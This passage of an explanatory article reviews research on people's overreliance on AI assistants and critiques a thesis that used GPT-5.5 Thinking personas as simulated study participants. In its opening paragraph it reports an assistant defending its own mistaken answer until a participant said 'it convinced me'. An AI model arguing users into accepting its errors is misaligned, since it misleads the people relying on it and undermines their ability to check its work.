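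The last pattern is the most surprising, because a company would probably count a pause and a follow-up question as signs of careful checking. People asked the same assistant that had made the mistake, and it defended its answer. One participant discussed a disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". But the pattern came from only nine people, and an assistant that admitted its mistakes might have had the opposite effect.

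The link between copying and overreliance is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears, because a person who pastes 20 of the assistant's recommendations into an itinerary will have more false statements in it than someone who pastes five, even if both check each one equally well. To separate copying from carelessness, the researchers would need to count the errors that people saw and considered, as well as those in the final text.

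Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, difficult tasks, low motivation and lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. Someone who copies quickly may be using their 15 minutes sensibly. Many windows also came from the same person and carried that person's overall score for the task, so the strength of the evidence for a pattern depends on how many people showed it, not how many windows. One of the patterns with high overreliance came from only seven people. The researchers say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so an employer shouldn't use these patterns to identify careless staff.

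### Simulated participants

Having AI play the participants avoids the cost and the ethical problems of testing people, but it doesn't directly measure people's judgement. For the bachelor's thesis *Too Distracted to Think Straight?* at Delft University of Technology, Glinkowski (2026) planned to test how distraction affects young adults' judgement of AI-generated statements. The study didn't obtain ethics approval for human participants, so Glinkowski used 159 AI personas aged 18 to 25 instead. GPT-5.5 Thinking played each persona and judged five true and five false statements.

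Personas under low load also had to remove tags from a sentence. Under high load, they also had to write that sentence in reverse word order and spell out a series of numbers. Accuracy was 87% without load, 84% under low load and 80% under high load. The difference between high load and no load was statistically reliable. Confidence also fell slightly under high load.

This looks like the result we would expect from distracted people, but it is evidence only about how GPT-5.5 Thinking responds to these prompts. Extra tasks in a prompt don't occupy a person's working memory. The model may have made more mistakes because the prompt was more complicated, or because it was imitating the expected behavior of a distracted young adult. In trial runs, a smaller Llama model judged every statement correctly whatever the load. A researcher could therefore find a harmful effect or none, depending on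 the model used.

The personas also answered too much alike. All 53 under high load rated the load they felt as 6, and all 53 without load gave the lowest possible rating for distraction. Real students would be unlikely to answer so uniformly. Glinkowski chose 159 personas using a standard sample-size calculation, which assumes independent participants from the population being studied. Generating 10,000 personas would give a more precise estimate of how one model behaves without adding information about people.

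Glinkowski warns that the results aren't direct evidence about young adults. The thesis also reports accuracy for true and false statements together, so it doesn't show whether the personas accepted more false ones under load. Simulated participants could still help find ambiguous instructions or software faults before a study begins. To plan the study's size, researchers also need rejection rates and the correlation between one person's answers. Simulated participants can't supply these, so a pilot with a few dozen real workers would be a better source.
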